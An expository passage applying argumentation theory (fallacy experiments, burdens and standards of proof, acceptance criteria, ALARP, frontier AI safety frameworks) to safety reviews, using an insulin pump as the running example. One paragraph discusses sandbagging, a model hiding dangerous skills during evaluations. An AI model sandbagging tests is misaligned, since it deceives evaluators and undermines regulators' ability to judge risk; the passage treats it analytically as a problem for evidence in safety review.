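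Participants read short dialogues and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, A says that a Ford drives better, and B answers that A doesn't know the first thing about cars. Other dialogues were similar in form but contained no fallacy. Most participants in the experiments on the freedom rule were Dutch secondary school pupils of about 17, and each rated 36 replies that broke the rule and 12 that did not. The table gives the average ratings for some of the fallacies. A larger effect size means participants distinguished the fallacy more sharply from the sound reply.

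| Fallacy | Rating of the fallacy | Rating of sound replies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | 2.04 | 5.64 | 0.57 |
| Direct personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 | 0.47 |
| "You do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 | 0.14 |
| Declaring a standpoint beyond question | 2.68 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 | 0.36 |
| Presenting a standpoint as self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 | 0.24 |
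| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 | 0.50 |
| "It can't be true, because that would be awful" | 3.92 | 4.39 | 0.00 |

Participants rated nearly every fallacy as clearly less reasonable than the sound replies. In experiments in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, they ranked the three kinds of personal attack in the same order as participants in the Dutch experiments had. In another experiment, 56 pupils also predicted how friends or relatives would judge such attacks, and their predictions did not differ significantly from their own judgments.

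The exception in the last row could matter in a safety review. "The motor can't be faulty, because we would have to recall every pump" is a fallacy of this kind. It resembles a sound argument that refutes a claim by showing that it implies something absurd, and participants did not reliably tell the two apart.

Rudeness could also explain the low ratings, since threats and insults are impolite. The researchers made the sound replies rude as well, and set the dialogues in domestic, political and scientific discussions. If politeness had driven the ratings, the political and scientific settings should have produced similar scores, because both are formal. But participants were stricter in the scientific setting, where they rated "you do it too" between 3.22 and 3.78, on the unreasonable side of the scale. This is encouraging for safety review, which resembles a scientific discussion more than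 a family argument.

These pupils were in a very different position from an expert reading a safety case, however. The experiments covered four of the ten rules and left out the starting-point rule, which a developer can break without drawing attention. The dialogues were also short and the fallacies blatant. Garssen says this was deliberate, because the project tested whether people disapprove of fallacies, not whether they notice them. He describes a Dutch lawyer who, on television, dismissed a critic as a quizmaster who knew nothing about such affairs. The critic had never claimed legal expertise, and neither the interviewer nor later commentators objected.

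People also rate a fallacy more leniently when they accept the standpoint it supports, as *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?* (2010) points out. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* reports that 70 pupils found it unreasonable to refuse to defend one's own side of a dispute, but less so when that side was the status quo or a common belief. An assessor who has trusted insulin pumps for twenty years may therefore be too lenient with a developer who says, "Pumps like this are in wide use, so you should show what is wrong with this one."

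De Angelis (2012), in *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory*, also argues that the ratings do not show why participants disapproved. Someone may object to a threat of violence because it is morally wrong, not because it stops the other person from stating a view. The experiments therefore show that people's judgments fit the rules, but not that people hold those rules. Van Eemeren and colleagues also accept that such data cannot show whether the rules help to resolve disputes. Trials with experienced assessors, using subtle breaches in realistic documents, would be better evidence about safety review, but nobody seems to have run them.

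### A company that will not give up its claim

*Investigations and the Critical Discussion Model* (2006) describes a critical discussion as one in which two parties agree to try to resolve their difference by using arguments and following a rational procedure. A company that has spent years working on a pump may not want to do this, and will defend its safety claim for as long as it can. A theory that assumes the company will retract the claim looks naive.

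Van Eemeren and Grootendorst recognised that goodwill is not always present. They call the ten rules first-order conditions. Second-order conditions concern the arguers' state of mind, such as their motivation and their ability to weigh several lines of argument, and third-order conditions concern the social circumstances. A real dispute that lacks these conditions falls short of the ideal, and comparing the two helps to identify where.

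The rules also govern only statements, so a company can comply unwillingly. It has to withdraw the claim from the safety case, but its managers may still believe that the pump is safe. A regulator can give the company some of the motive it lacks by refusing to process an application that still contains an undefended claim. This does not work where the regulator depends on the company's goodwill, so the objection still holds in those cases.

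Bias is harder to deal with, because it affects people who sincerely want to follow the rules. Gascón cites an experiment in which 71% of participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while only 56% accepted valid arguments with unbelievable ones. In another study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the research that contradicted their view less convincing. Developers who believe in their pump are likely to misjudge the tests in the same way, and so is an assessor who dislikes the company. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst allow the parties to swap roles, so that the doubter defends the standpoint and its author attacks it, which they thought could make the test more rigorous. A developer could do this inside the company before submitting the safety case, though an engineer told to attack a colleague's work may not try very hard.

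### Two people agree, but the public has to live with it

The patients who will use the insulin pump took no part in the discussion. If the assessor withdraws her doubt, she and the developer have resolved their own difference of opinion, but it is not obvious why that should settle anything for anyone else.

One answer is to separate the discussion from the decision. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser treat adjudication, such as a court case, as a different activity from critical discussion. In adjudication, each side argues to convince the adjudicator instead of the other side. Most court rules, such as those on who has to prove what and which evidence counts, are still specific versions of the rules for critical discussion. On this view, a regulator's authority over the public comes from the law, and the discussion gives the regulator tested arguments on which to base its decision.

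The theory can also cover people who only listen. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2011), in *Exploiting the room for strategic maneuvering in argumentative discourse*, discuss arguers who address one opponent directly and a *third-party antagonist* indirectly. In a televised election debate, the politicians mostly want to convince the viewers, and they answer each other because the viewers expect it. A developer's replies to an assessor may likewise really be meant for a minister or investors. An assessor who gets a polished answer to a question she did not ask should consider who it is for.

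Lewiński (2014), in *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework*, thinks such repairs do not solve the basic problem. Analysts who use a two-party model either sort everyone into a camp for and a camp against, or split the dispute into many separate pairs. For the pump, the first method would put a nurse worried about loose sensors and an insurer worried about cost in the same camp, though answering one would not answer the other. The second would keep their doubts separate but miss that a cheaper sensor might satisfy the insurer and alarm the nurse.

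Under the pragma-dialectical rules, a developer who has successfully defended a claim to an assessor does not have to defend it again to that assessor, but may have to defend it to others. A patients' group that was not part of the review can therefore raise the same questions, and the developer cannot dismiss them by replying that the assessor was satisfied. The licence may be legally binding on the group, but the group's difference of opinion with the developer is still unresolved.

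## Agreeing starting points and acceptance criteria before review

A patients' group may reject the pump's licence because it never accepted the value of maxDose, or because it never accepted that the developer could choose its own tests. In pragma-dialectics, the first complaint is about *material* starting points, the statements that both parties may argue from, including facts, definitions and values. The second is about *procedural* starting points, the rules of the argument, such as who defends what and how the exchange ends.

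The table shows what a planning meeting for the pump might settle. The answers are invented.

| Question | Kind | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | Material | The pump with software version 4.2 and the production motor |
| Who will use it, and where? | Material | Adults at home, after a training session |
| What counts as harm? | Material | An overdose, a missed dose or an infection that needs hospital treatment |
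| How often may a dose exceed maxDose? | Material | Less than once in 100,000 doses |
| Who argues? | Procedural | The developer defends the claim and the assessor questions it |
| What evidence counts? | Procedural | Tests on production pumps, some of them with a loose sensor |
| How strong must the evidence be? | Procedural | A 95% confidence bound below the agreed rate |
| How does the review end? | Procedural | After two rounds of written questions, with a list of open doubts |

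Parties can easily agree on the permitted rate and forget to agree on how strong the evidence must be. The 400 clean tests give a best estimate of zero, which meets any target, but their 95% upper bound is one in 134, about 750 times the permitted rate. If the parties had agreed only on "one in 100,000", each could honestly believe that the tests had proved its point.

### Rewriting "the pump is safe"

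ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, the international standard for assurance cases, requires a top-level claim but sets no requirements on the quality of a case's contents. A developer could therefore conform to it with the claim "the pump is safe".

The claim that the device is "safe" is nearly impossible to contest without an explanation of the term. Suppose a patient gets an infection where the needle enters the skin. The assessor calls this a refutation, and the developer replies that every needle carries that risk and "safe" never meant otherwise. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, by Adelard, the British consultancy that developed the CAE notation for safety arguments, defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. A claim may also come with an explanation of its terms and scope, and this one needs it.

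The first step in fixing a vague safety claim is to name the system and its use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises that "System X is acceptably safe" is a less powerful claim than one that states how the system will be operated. The developer might write, "The pump with software version 4.2 is acceptably safe for adults who use it at home after a training session." This wording lets the assessor object that the tests ran on version 4.1, or that nobody tested the pump in a hot bathroom.

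"Acceptably safe" still has to be defined. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask for precise statements about the system and its environment, which may include probabilities. One of their five building blocks for arguments, *concretion*, replaces a vague claim with a more definite one. For the overdose hazard, the developer might replace "acceptably safe" with "fewer than one dose in 100,000 exceeds maxDose".

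A patient who takes ten doses a day takes 3,650 a year, so a pump that only just met the target would give that patient one excessive dose about every 27 years. Among 10,000 patients, that would be about 365 excessive doses a year. The assessor may well think this is too many, and could not have made that argument against the word "acceptably".

The claim also needs limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots, recommends that a top-level claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and the criteria for acceptable risk. Developers should also state which changes would make them restrict or retest the system. For the pump, these would include a new motor or a different sensor.

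Each narrower claim leaves something out. The claim about maxDose covers one of the eight hazards on the pump's list, so the developer needs claims about the others, such as the flat battery and infection, and a reason to think the list is complete. Developers can also narrow a claim until it is true but useless, for example by promising safety only for patients whose sensors never come loose. MISRA, a British body that writes guidelines for vehicle software, offers some protection against this in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). It defines its terms and how they relate, then suggests a top-level claim about avoiding harm to people. It applies this claim both to the transport service the vehicle belongs to and to the vehicle's whole life, from development to decommissioning.

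A definition can also be circular. If "acceptably safe" meant "signed off by the responsible officials", the officials could not sign off the pump because it was acceptably safe.

### How much risk is acceptable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this making a risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a mining death. An employer has to compare a risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

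Suppose a mechanical stop would add £20 to each of 10,000 insulin pumps, or £200,000 in total. If the stops would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the pumps' lifetime, they would cost £2 million for each death prevented. British officials value preventing a death at roughly that amount, so the cost is not grossly disproportionate and the developer should fit the stop. At £2,000 a pump, the cost per death prevented would be £200 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

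Regulators combine this test with numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, including those on offshore platforms, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public. It regarded a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

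The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has its own numerical targets. For accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people, its inspectors expect a frequency below one in 100,000 a year and aim for one in 10 million. These figures do not decide a case by themselves. ONR describes its guide to safety cases as support for inspectors' "regulatory judgement", and the duty to do what is reasonably practicable still applies below one in 10 million.

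Frontier AI has no equivalent set of public numbers. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a frontier AI safety case gives an example criterion, under which a system is unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million or more. This is as strict as ONR's lower figure, but for a bigger accident. Nuclear engineers can estimate accident frequencies partly from records of valve and pump failures, but no comparable records exist for an AI system that helps someone make a weapon.

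The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies mainly on what a model can do. Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to describe and justify, in their safety frameworks, how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control), they must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also explain why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

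OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta has declined and must show in another way that it complies with the law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, January 2026) reported that signatories had been expected to comply since August 2025 and that the European Commission would start enforcement in August 2026. Companies still choose the tiers themselves.

AI companies' published acceptance criteria have so far been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%. No company documented how it had chosen its tolerance, and none combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI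 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not state an acceptable probability for it. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. Outside reviewers of one of its safety cases had to define severe harm themselves.

These scores measure what companies have published. A company may have stricter rules in private, but a challenger can only hold it to rules she can see.

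### The assessor's own assurance case

Developers usually write the only structured argument in a review, so they have to guess what the assessor wants to see. *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) proposes that assessors write assurance cases too. An assurance case is a safety case that may also cover other properties, such as security. The assessor's case sets out what she needs to establish before accepting the developer's.

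They worked through part of an example with an expert who knew the American nuclear rules. The example concerns the system that starts an emergency shutdown, or "trip", in the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. Their first claim was that nothing in the system's surroundings would impair its ability to trip the reactor. This was too broad for the study, so they narrowed it in two steps. The final claim was that the system's own design would not turn a credible failure of the equipment feeding it signals into a missed trip.

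They then split the claim into one part about design and another about operation and maintenance. The design part covers single random failures, such as a broken valve, and failures that affect several components together, such as those caused by an earthquake or a design error. It also has a branch for everything else, because the American regulator describes its design criteria as incomplete.

For single random failures, the assessor checks that the engineers identified them, described their causes and effects, and dealt with them. At each step she looks for reasons to think the method was adequate and records showing that the engineers applied it properly. A developer who had these criteria at the start could collect the right records while doing the work.

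Developers often argue separately that the requirements are right and that the device meets them. The assessor's opening claim in Gao and colleagues draws on both arguments, so it helps her find gaps between them. In the pump's case, a claim about the dose that reaches the patient would have exposed the missing step between the software and the motor. Gao and colleagues' claim could never be the top-level claim of an application, though, because a safe protection system needs more than that.

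The researchers built the example from documents the applicant had already submitted, so it does not quite show criteria fixed in advance. They do argue that agreeing beforehand on common critical situations makes reviews more efficient, and they hope for templates that both sides can accept. They report no measurements of time saved or faults found.

If an assessor publishes a list of the records she expects, some developers will produce exactly those records and look no further. She can reduce this danger by stating that the list is a minimum. Writing the list does not shift the burden of proof to her, because she still makes no claim about the system.

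### Fixing the criteria early

If the developer and assessor don't agree on criteria before review, a developer who discovers that one dose in 50,000 exceeds maxDose can decide that this was always acceptable. An assessor who dislikes the company can ask for a million tests after it has run 300,000. Early agreement prevents both and gives the designers a target. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible.

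Google DeepMind's framework shows how a criterion can become harder to check. Version 2.0, from 2025, had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0, from the same year, uses "historical rates" as the comparison and gives no example. The company also merged two cyberattack thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one definition, and added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model because the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

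xAI's changes were mostly procedural. In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. By August it said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications, and that it "may notify" the police. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though they allow that some may reflect learning, or that internal practice may not have changed at all.

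Anthropic made a larger change more openly in early 2026, when it released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published extensive reasons. Critics could then dispute those reasons, which is much better than having to notice that a sentence was missing. But Anthropic was still the proponent, and it changed a rule that others had expected to judge it by.

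The best argument for allowing such changes is that people often set criteria before they understand the hazard. Gao and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose operators had built a seawall against tsunamis but underestimated how high the water could rise. The waves in 2011 reached 13 to 14 metres. At Three Mile Island, safety analysts had assumed that a small leak of reactor coolant would be less serious than a large one, but it turned out to be worse. A review that held both parties to those assumptions would have accepted the plants.

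Buhl and colleagues similarly think that highly specific commitments may be inappropriate for more capable future AI systems, because developers understand these systems poorly and their safeguards are changing fast. A process for finding new hazards would help, but nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to one. OpenAI's earlier framework included a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk.

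Gao and colleagues recommend putting the parts of a safety argument most likely to change low in the tree, so that the top can stay the same when they do. Applying this to acceptance criteria keeps most of the benefits of both early agreement and later revision. The parties agree early on what counts as harm and how much of it is tolerable, and leave test methods and capability thresholds open to revision. For example, if someone discovers that loose sensors cause overdoses, the developer needs different tests, but patients' tolerance for overdoses hasn't changed.

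Sometimes a party will want to change the top of the tree as well. It should then publish its reasons and report how the system does under both the old and new criteria, so that readers can see whether the change decided the result. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires part of this. Large developers must publish a safety framework, along with any material change to it and a justification for that change. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

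The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the document and can promise little, which leaves it little to breach. Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors', so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking any rule. The companies argue that a fixed threshold would put a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one. Both problems would shrink if an outside body set the tolerable level of harm for all developers, as British regulators do for nuclear sites, and left each developer to show how it meets that level.

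### When the parties share too little

Parties can agree on criteria only if they already share some starting points. The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that sometimes they share too little. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate may agree on every biological fact and still differ over whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. Their views on this are tied to many other beliefs about life, duty and religion, so they have no neutral starting point. Fogelin called such disagreements deep and concluded that argument cannot resolve them. Anger or stubbornness alone does not make a disagreement deep.

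Most disputes in a safety review are shallow by this standard. A developer and an assessor who disagree about what 400 tests show both accept probability theory, so a calculation can settle much of the disagreement. The dispute goes deeper if a patients' representative believes that no preventable death is acceptable, while the regulator works with a yearly limit.

AI evaluations can produce a deep disagreement about evidence. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed every test for dangerous skills, and a challenger replies that a model that was *sandbagging*, or hiding its abilities during tests, would fail them too. Both sides might still accept the result of an experiment in which researchers train a model to hide a skill and see whether the evaluators detect it. But if the challenger answers that a cleverer model would hide better, and says the same about every further experiment,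 the two no longer agree on what could count as evidence.

Other philosophers have found Fogelin too pessimistic. Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people often create common ground by arguing, so they need not have it all at the start. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that suspending judgement can be a rational way to resolve a deep disagreement. But a regulator has to grant or refuse a licence, and if it presumes that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise, suspending judgement means refusal. A challenger who wants to block a product therefore has a reason to declare every disagreement deep. The adjudicator can ask the challenger what evidence would change her mind and, if she answers "none", which belief explains that answer.

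The review can still be useful when the disagreement is real. The parties can settle the questions that do not depend on it, such as whether the motor injects what the software orders. They can also agree that the claim stands if clean tests count as evidence and has no support otherwise. Sometimes the developer can remove the disputed premise by changing the design. If a mechanical stop cannot pass more than maxDose, trust in the software tests matters much less. Similarly, a hidden skill has fewer ways to do harm if the model has no access to laboratories or the internet.

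None of this will reconcile the regulator with the representative who accepts no preventable deaths. A body with the authority to set the limit, probably a legislature, has to choose it. The safety case should record the limit as that body's decision, because the representative has not conceded it.

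## Burden of proof: who must show what, and how strongly

A developer and an assessor can agree on every definition and criterion for the insulin pump and still finish the review with the evidence evenly balanced. The regulator has to grant or refuse the licence anyway, and rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses. Lawyers have worked on these rules the longest, and they use "burden of proof" to mean several different things.

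### Three burdens

Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three burdens. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to establish a claim to the required standard by the end of the case, or lose on that claim. The *evidential burden*, which they call the burden of production, is the duty to bring enough evidence on an issue for the court to consider it at all. The *tactical burden* is the practical need to respond at a given moment because one would otherwise probably lose. The law assigns the first two, while the tactical burden depends on how the argument is going.

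Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, identify each burden by who would lose in a given situation. The evidential burden is on the party who loses if nobody offers any evidence. The burden of persuasion is on the party who loses if the evidence is balanced at the end. The tactical burden is on the party who would probably lose if the dispute stopped now.

In a murder trial, the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different people. The prosecution must produce evidence of the killing and the intent and persuade the court of both. But it can't anticipate every defence, so a defendant who pleads self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the victim's knife. The prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. By contrast, civil courts usually require the defendant to prove an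 exception. A defendant who says she was insane when she accepted a contract loses if the evidence about her sanity is balanced.

One issue in the review of the pump is whether a badly connected glucose sensor can cause an overdose. The developer has the burden of persuasion on this throughout, because it claims that the pump is safe. It also has the evidential burden, because poor sensor contact was on its own hazard list. If the safety case contains nothing about it, the assessor can send the case back without weighing any evidence.

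Suppose the developer submits 50 tests in which engineers unplugged the sensor and the pump stopped and sounded an alarm. This meets the developer's evidential burden, which plays no further part. The assessor would probably lose on this issue if she stayed silent, so she has the tactical burden. She points out that the engineers always unplugged the sensor completely, and that a half-attached sensor might send a false high reading, which would make the pump inject too much. The tactical burden returns to the developer, which runs more tests with half-attached sensors and gets mixed results. If the review ends there, the developer loses, because it has had the burden of persuasion all along.

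The burden of proof for a hazard that nobody has listed could work more like the burden for self-defence. An assessor who worries that airport scanners disturb the pump might have to bring some evidence, such as a report from a traveller whose pump reset itself. The developer would then have to persuade the regulator that scanners do not make the pump unsafe, and the assessor would not have to prove that they do.

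Prakken and Sartor think that lawyers who describe the evidential burden as shifting back and forth confuse it with the tactical burden. An assessor who made the same mistake after the first 50 tests could fall for the fallacy of shifting the burden of proof. She only has to raise enough doubt to stop the developer from meeting its burden.

Parties in Dutch and Italian civil courts also have a burden of contesting. A judge must accept a factual claim that the other party has not contested, even without evidence. This saves time when both litigants have a reason to object. The rule would be a poor fit for a safety review, as would Mackenzie's rule that silence means consent.

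### Four standards of proof

A burden of persuasion needs a standard of proof, which sets how strong the support for a claim must be. Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens* defines four legal standards in Carneades, a computer model of argument. An audience, such as a judge or a regulator, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if it is *applicable*, meaning the audience accepts its premises and does not accept any exception to it.

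In the table, *P* is the weight of the strongest applicable argument for the claim and *C* is the weight of the strongest one against it, or 0 if there is none. The rules of the particular dialogue must supply the numerical thresholds α, β and γ.

| Standard | Condition | What it demands of the claim that the pump is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the claim | One usable piece of evidence, even if the evidence against is stronger |
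| Preponderance of evidence | The same, and *P* > *C* | The best argument for safety outweighs the best objection, however slightly |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The same, and *P* > α and *P* − *C* > β | The best argument for safety is strong in itself and much stronger than the best objection |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The same, and *C* < γ | Every remaining objection is also weak |

Suppose the rules set α at 0.6, β at 0.3 and γ at 0.2. The regulator gives a weight of 0.8 to the argument from the software proof and the motor, 0.4 to the argument from the tests, and 0.35 to the objection that the motor sometimes ran on after the stop signal. The claim meets the first three standards, since 0.8 is above 0.6 and exceeds 0.35 by 0.45, which is more than 0.3. It fails the standard of reasonable doubt because 0.35 is above 0.2.

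The developer cannot fix this by adding another argument for safety, however strong. It has to answer the objection, for example by showing that the overruns came from a prototype motor. This suits safety work, because evidence that one part of the pump works well should not outweigh a known fault in another.

Only the strongest argument on each side counts, so ten weak arguments count for no more than the best of them. Gordon and Walton do not add weights because arguments are rarely independent. They borrow an example from Prakken in which two witnesses agree but belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false. The pump's proof and tests both rely on the same specification, so a regulator who wants to credit both has to weigh them as one combined argument.

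These definitions also have a weakness when nobody argues against the claim. *C* is then 0, so any applicable argument with a weight above 0 meets the preponderance standard, and the extra condition for reasonable doubt is met automatically. That leaves only the thresholds α and β for the developer to meet, so a regulator who expects weak challenges should set them high.

### When both sides assert something

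People often assign the burden of proof by the maxim that whoever asserts must prove. This works in most licence applications, where only the developer asserts anything. In a mixed dispute, such as one over withdrawing a pump that patients already use, each side has to prove its own claim, and if both fail, the maxim doesn't settle whether patients keep their pumps. The wording of a claim can't show who bears the burden either, because "the pump is unsafe" can be rephrased as "the pump does not meet the target", which sounds like a mere denial.

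Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* assigns the burden of proof by *presumption*. A position with a presumption in its favour stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, and Whately held that there is a presumption against every change. On this view, the Protestant reformers had to justify each doctrine they changed but not those they kept. By the same reasoning, a company that fits a new motor to an approved pump would have to justify the motor but not the unchanged software. Engineers would like to work this way, but the software may be unsafe with the new motor if it relied on how quickly the old one stopped.

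Presumptions can also conflict. In another of Whately's examples, someone who proposes removing a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself and that its defenders must show it to be necessary. A company could make this argument against a ban on its pump. A patients' group could answer that there is a presumption against exposing people to a dangerous device. Whately lets one presumption rebut another, but his examples don't show the regulator how to rank these two.

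He also noticed that having the presumption can be a disadvantage. People who grow up taking their religion for granted never look for the reasons behind it, so the first objections they meet strike them with unusual force. A company that has sold the same pump for twenty years could be in a similar position if the engineers who knew why it was safe have retired.

### A threshold from the costs of error

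The regulator can rank the two presumptions by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the probability that the pump is safe enough. Compared with refusing the pump, accepting it brings a benefit *B* if it is safe enough and a loss *L* if it is not. *B* includes the injection errors that the pump would prevent.

Refusing then has a value of 0, and accepting has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The regulator should accept only if this is above 0, which means that *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or

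*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If the harm from wrongly accepting a safety argument equals the gain from rightly accepting it, the threshold for acceptance is 0.5, which resembles the preponderance standard. If the harm is 999 times the gain, the threshold is 0.999.

Suppose the safety case puts *p* at 0.9995. Accepting the pump is then worth 0.9995*B* − 0.0005 × 999*B*, or 0.5*B*. The assessor then raises a doubt that lowers *p* to 0.998. Accepting is now worth 0.998*B* − 0.002 × 999*B*, or −*B*, so the decision reverses, although everyone still thinks the pump is almost certainly safe.

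The doubt need not be strong. It reduces the odds that the pump is safe from 1,999:1 to 499:1. By Bayes' theorem, this takes only an observation that is about four times as likely if the pump is unsafe as if it is safe.

Under the formula, it also does not matter which side has to make the claim. Requiring the company to show that the pump is safe with a probability above 0.999 leads to the same decisions as requiring the regulator to show that it is unsafe with a probability of at least 0.001. A rule that challengers must prove danger does harm mainly because people tend to read "prove" as "show to be more likely than not". The formula does not determine who should collect the evidence, so the regulator still has to assign the evidential burden separately. It also does not cover the option of postponing the decision and asking for more tests.

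Courts face the same trade-off. In his article *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow points out that the strictness of the burden determines how errors divide between holding the wrong people liable and clearing people who are liable. He found that earlier scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to how strict it should be.

Statistical tests involve a similar choice, which researchers often make by habit. *Determining Error Bounds for Hypothesis Tests in Risk Assessment* (McBurney and Parsons, 2001) explains that, for a given sample size, fewer false alarms mean more missed effects. Scientists normally limit false alarms to 5% or 1% and accept whatever rate of missed effects follows. Suppose a regulator fails the pump if any of 400 test doses exceeds maxDose. A pump that just meets the target of one excessive dose in 100,000 would fail only 0.4% of the time, but a pump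 a hundred times worse would still pass 67% of the time.

McBurney and Parsons think that guarding against false positives suits science, where it limits the false discoveries that researchers report to each other. For regulation, they want the limits on error set case by case, according to the consequences of each error. They also reject always guarding against missed dangers, because banning a product can harm people's health too.

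The objection to this approach is that nobody knows the numbers. Regulators may not foresee every consequence, and the people affected may disagree about how bad each one is. McBurney and Parsons suggest replacing numbers with labels such as "very likely", but such coarse labels could not distinguish 0.9995 from 0.998. Gordon and Walton argue that standards of proof should not be read as probabilities at all, since people argue precisely when they lack the statistics. A regulator can still use the formula without an exact *p*. If *L* is hundreds of times *B*, a doubt that would be trivial in an ordinary conversation may be enough to refuse a licence.

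### Belief without a decision

The formula depends on the costs and gains of an action, which suggests that there is no burden of proof without a decision. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued along these lines in 2007. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict. In a discussion, people often want only to become more or less confident of something, and it may not matter whether their confidence passes any particular point. Two engineers arguing about the pump over lunch can both end up a little less sure that it is safe, without either having failed to meet a burden of proof.

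*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies to Hahn and Oaksford. It traces part of their case to Richard Gaskins, a critic of burden-of-proof arguments, and answers him with the legal scholar Ronald Allen, who held that burdens give structure to decisions under uncertainty by using precise standards announced in advance. This is a good defence of burdens in courts and licensing offices, but Hahn and Oaksford already accept them there. The paper also argues that theorists need the burden of proof to explain fallacies such as the argument from ignorance. A probabilist could explain that mistake without burdens, because a failure to find danger is good evidence of safety only if somebody looked hard for it. Aijaz and colleagues offer a better reply. They suggest that an uneven duty to argue can help people find the truth, which applies to informal conversation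 as well.

A safety review ends in a decision, so Hahn and Oaksford's argument matters mainly for the smaller claims inside the safety case. In Carneades, every statement has its own standard of proof. Suppose the claim that the pump is safe depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, and the assessor accepts each as established. The probability that all ten are true is only about 60%. On Hahn and Oaksford's view, she should carry the uncertainty in each premise forward and apply a threshold once, when the regulator decides on the licence. This is the better practice wherever she has usable probabilities. Where she doesn't, she can still record how narrowly each premise passed.

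### Letting the burden settle a conflict

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) uses a two-stage labelling of arguments to show how a burden of persuasion can decide a conflict without probabilities.

In stage one, an argument is accepted (IN) if all its attackers are rejected (OUT), and rejected if at least one attacker is accepted. All others are undecided. If several labellings are possible, the method uses the one that accepts the fewest arguments.

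Stage two revises only the undecided arguments. If a party has the burden of persuasion on a claim, its argument for the claim becomes OUT when an opposing argument that is at least as strong is not OUT, or when any step in the argument is undecided. The argument for the opposite conclusion becomes IN unless a stronger accepted argument contradicts it or one of its steps is OUT.

Suppose one laboratory finds that the pump's motor injects the amount the software orders, and an equally good laboratory finds that it doesn't. The company uses the first result to argue that the pump is safe, and a challenger uses the second to argue that it is unsafe.

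| Argument | Stage one | Stage two, company must prove "safe" | Stage two, challenger must prove "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motor works | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The motor does not work | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The motor works, so the pump is safe | Undecided | OUT | IN |
| The motor does not work, so the pump is unsafe | Undecided | IN | OUT |

The evidence is the same in every column, and only the burden of proof determines which conclusion stands. If one laboratory's result were clearly stronger, stage one would have settled the matter and the burden would have made no difference.

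Labelling "the pump is unsafe" IN suggests more than the evidence shows. The label means only that the regulator should act as if the pump were unsafe. In most licence reviews nobody argues that the pump is unsafe, so this problem doesn't arise. In those reviews the argument for safety is OUT because one of its steps is in doubt.

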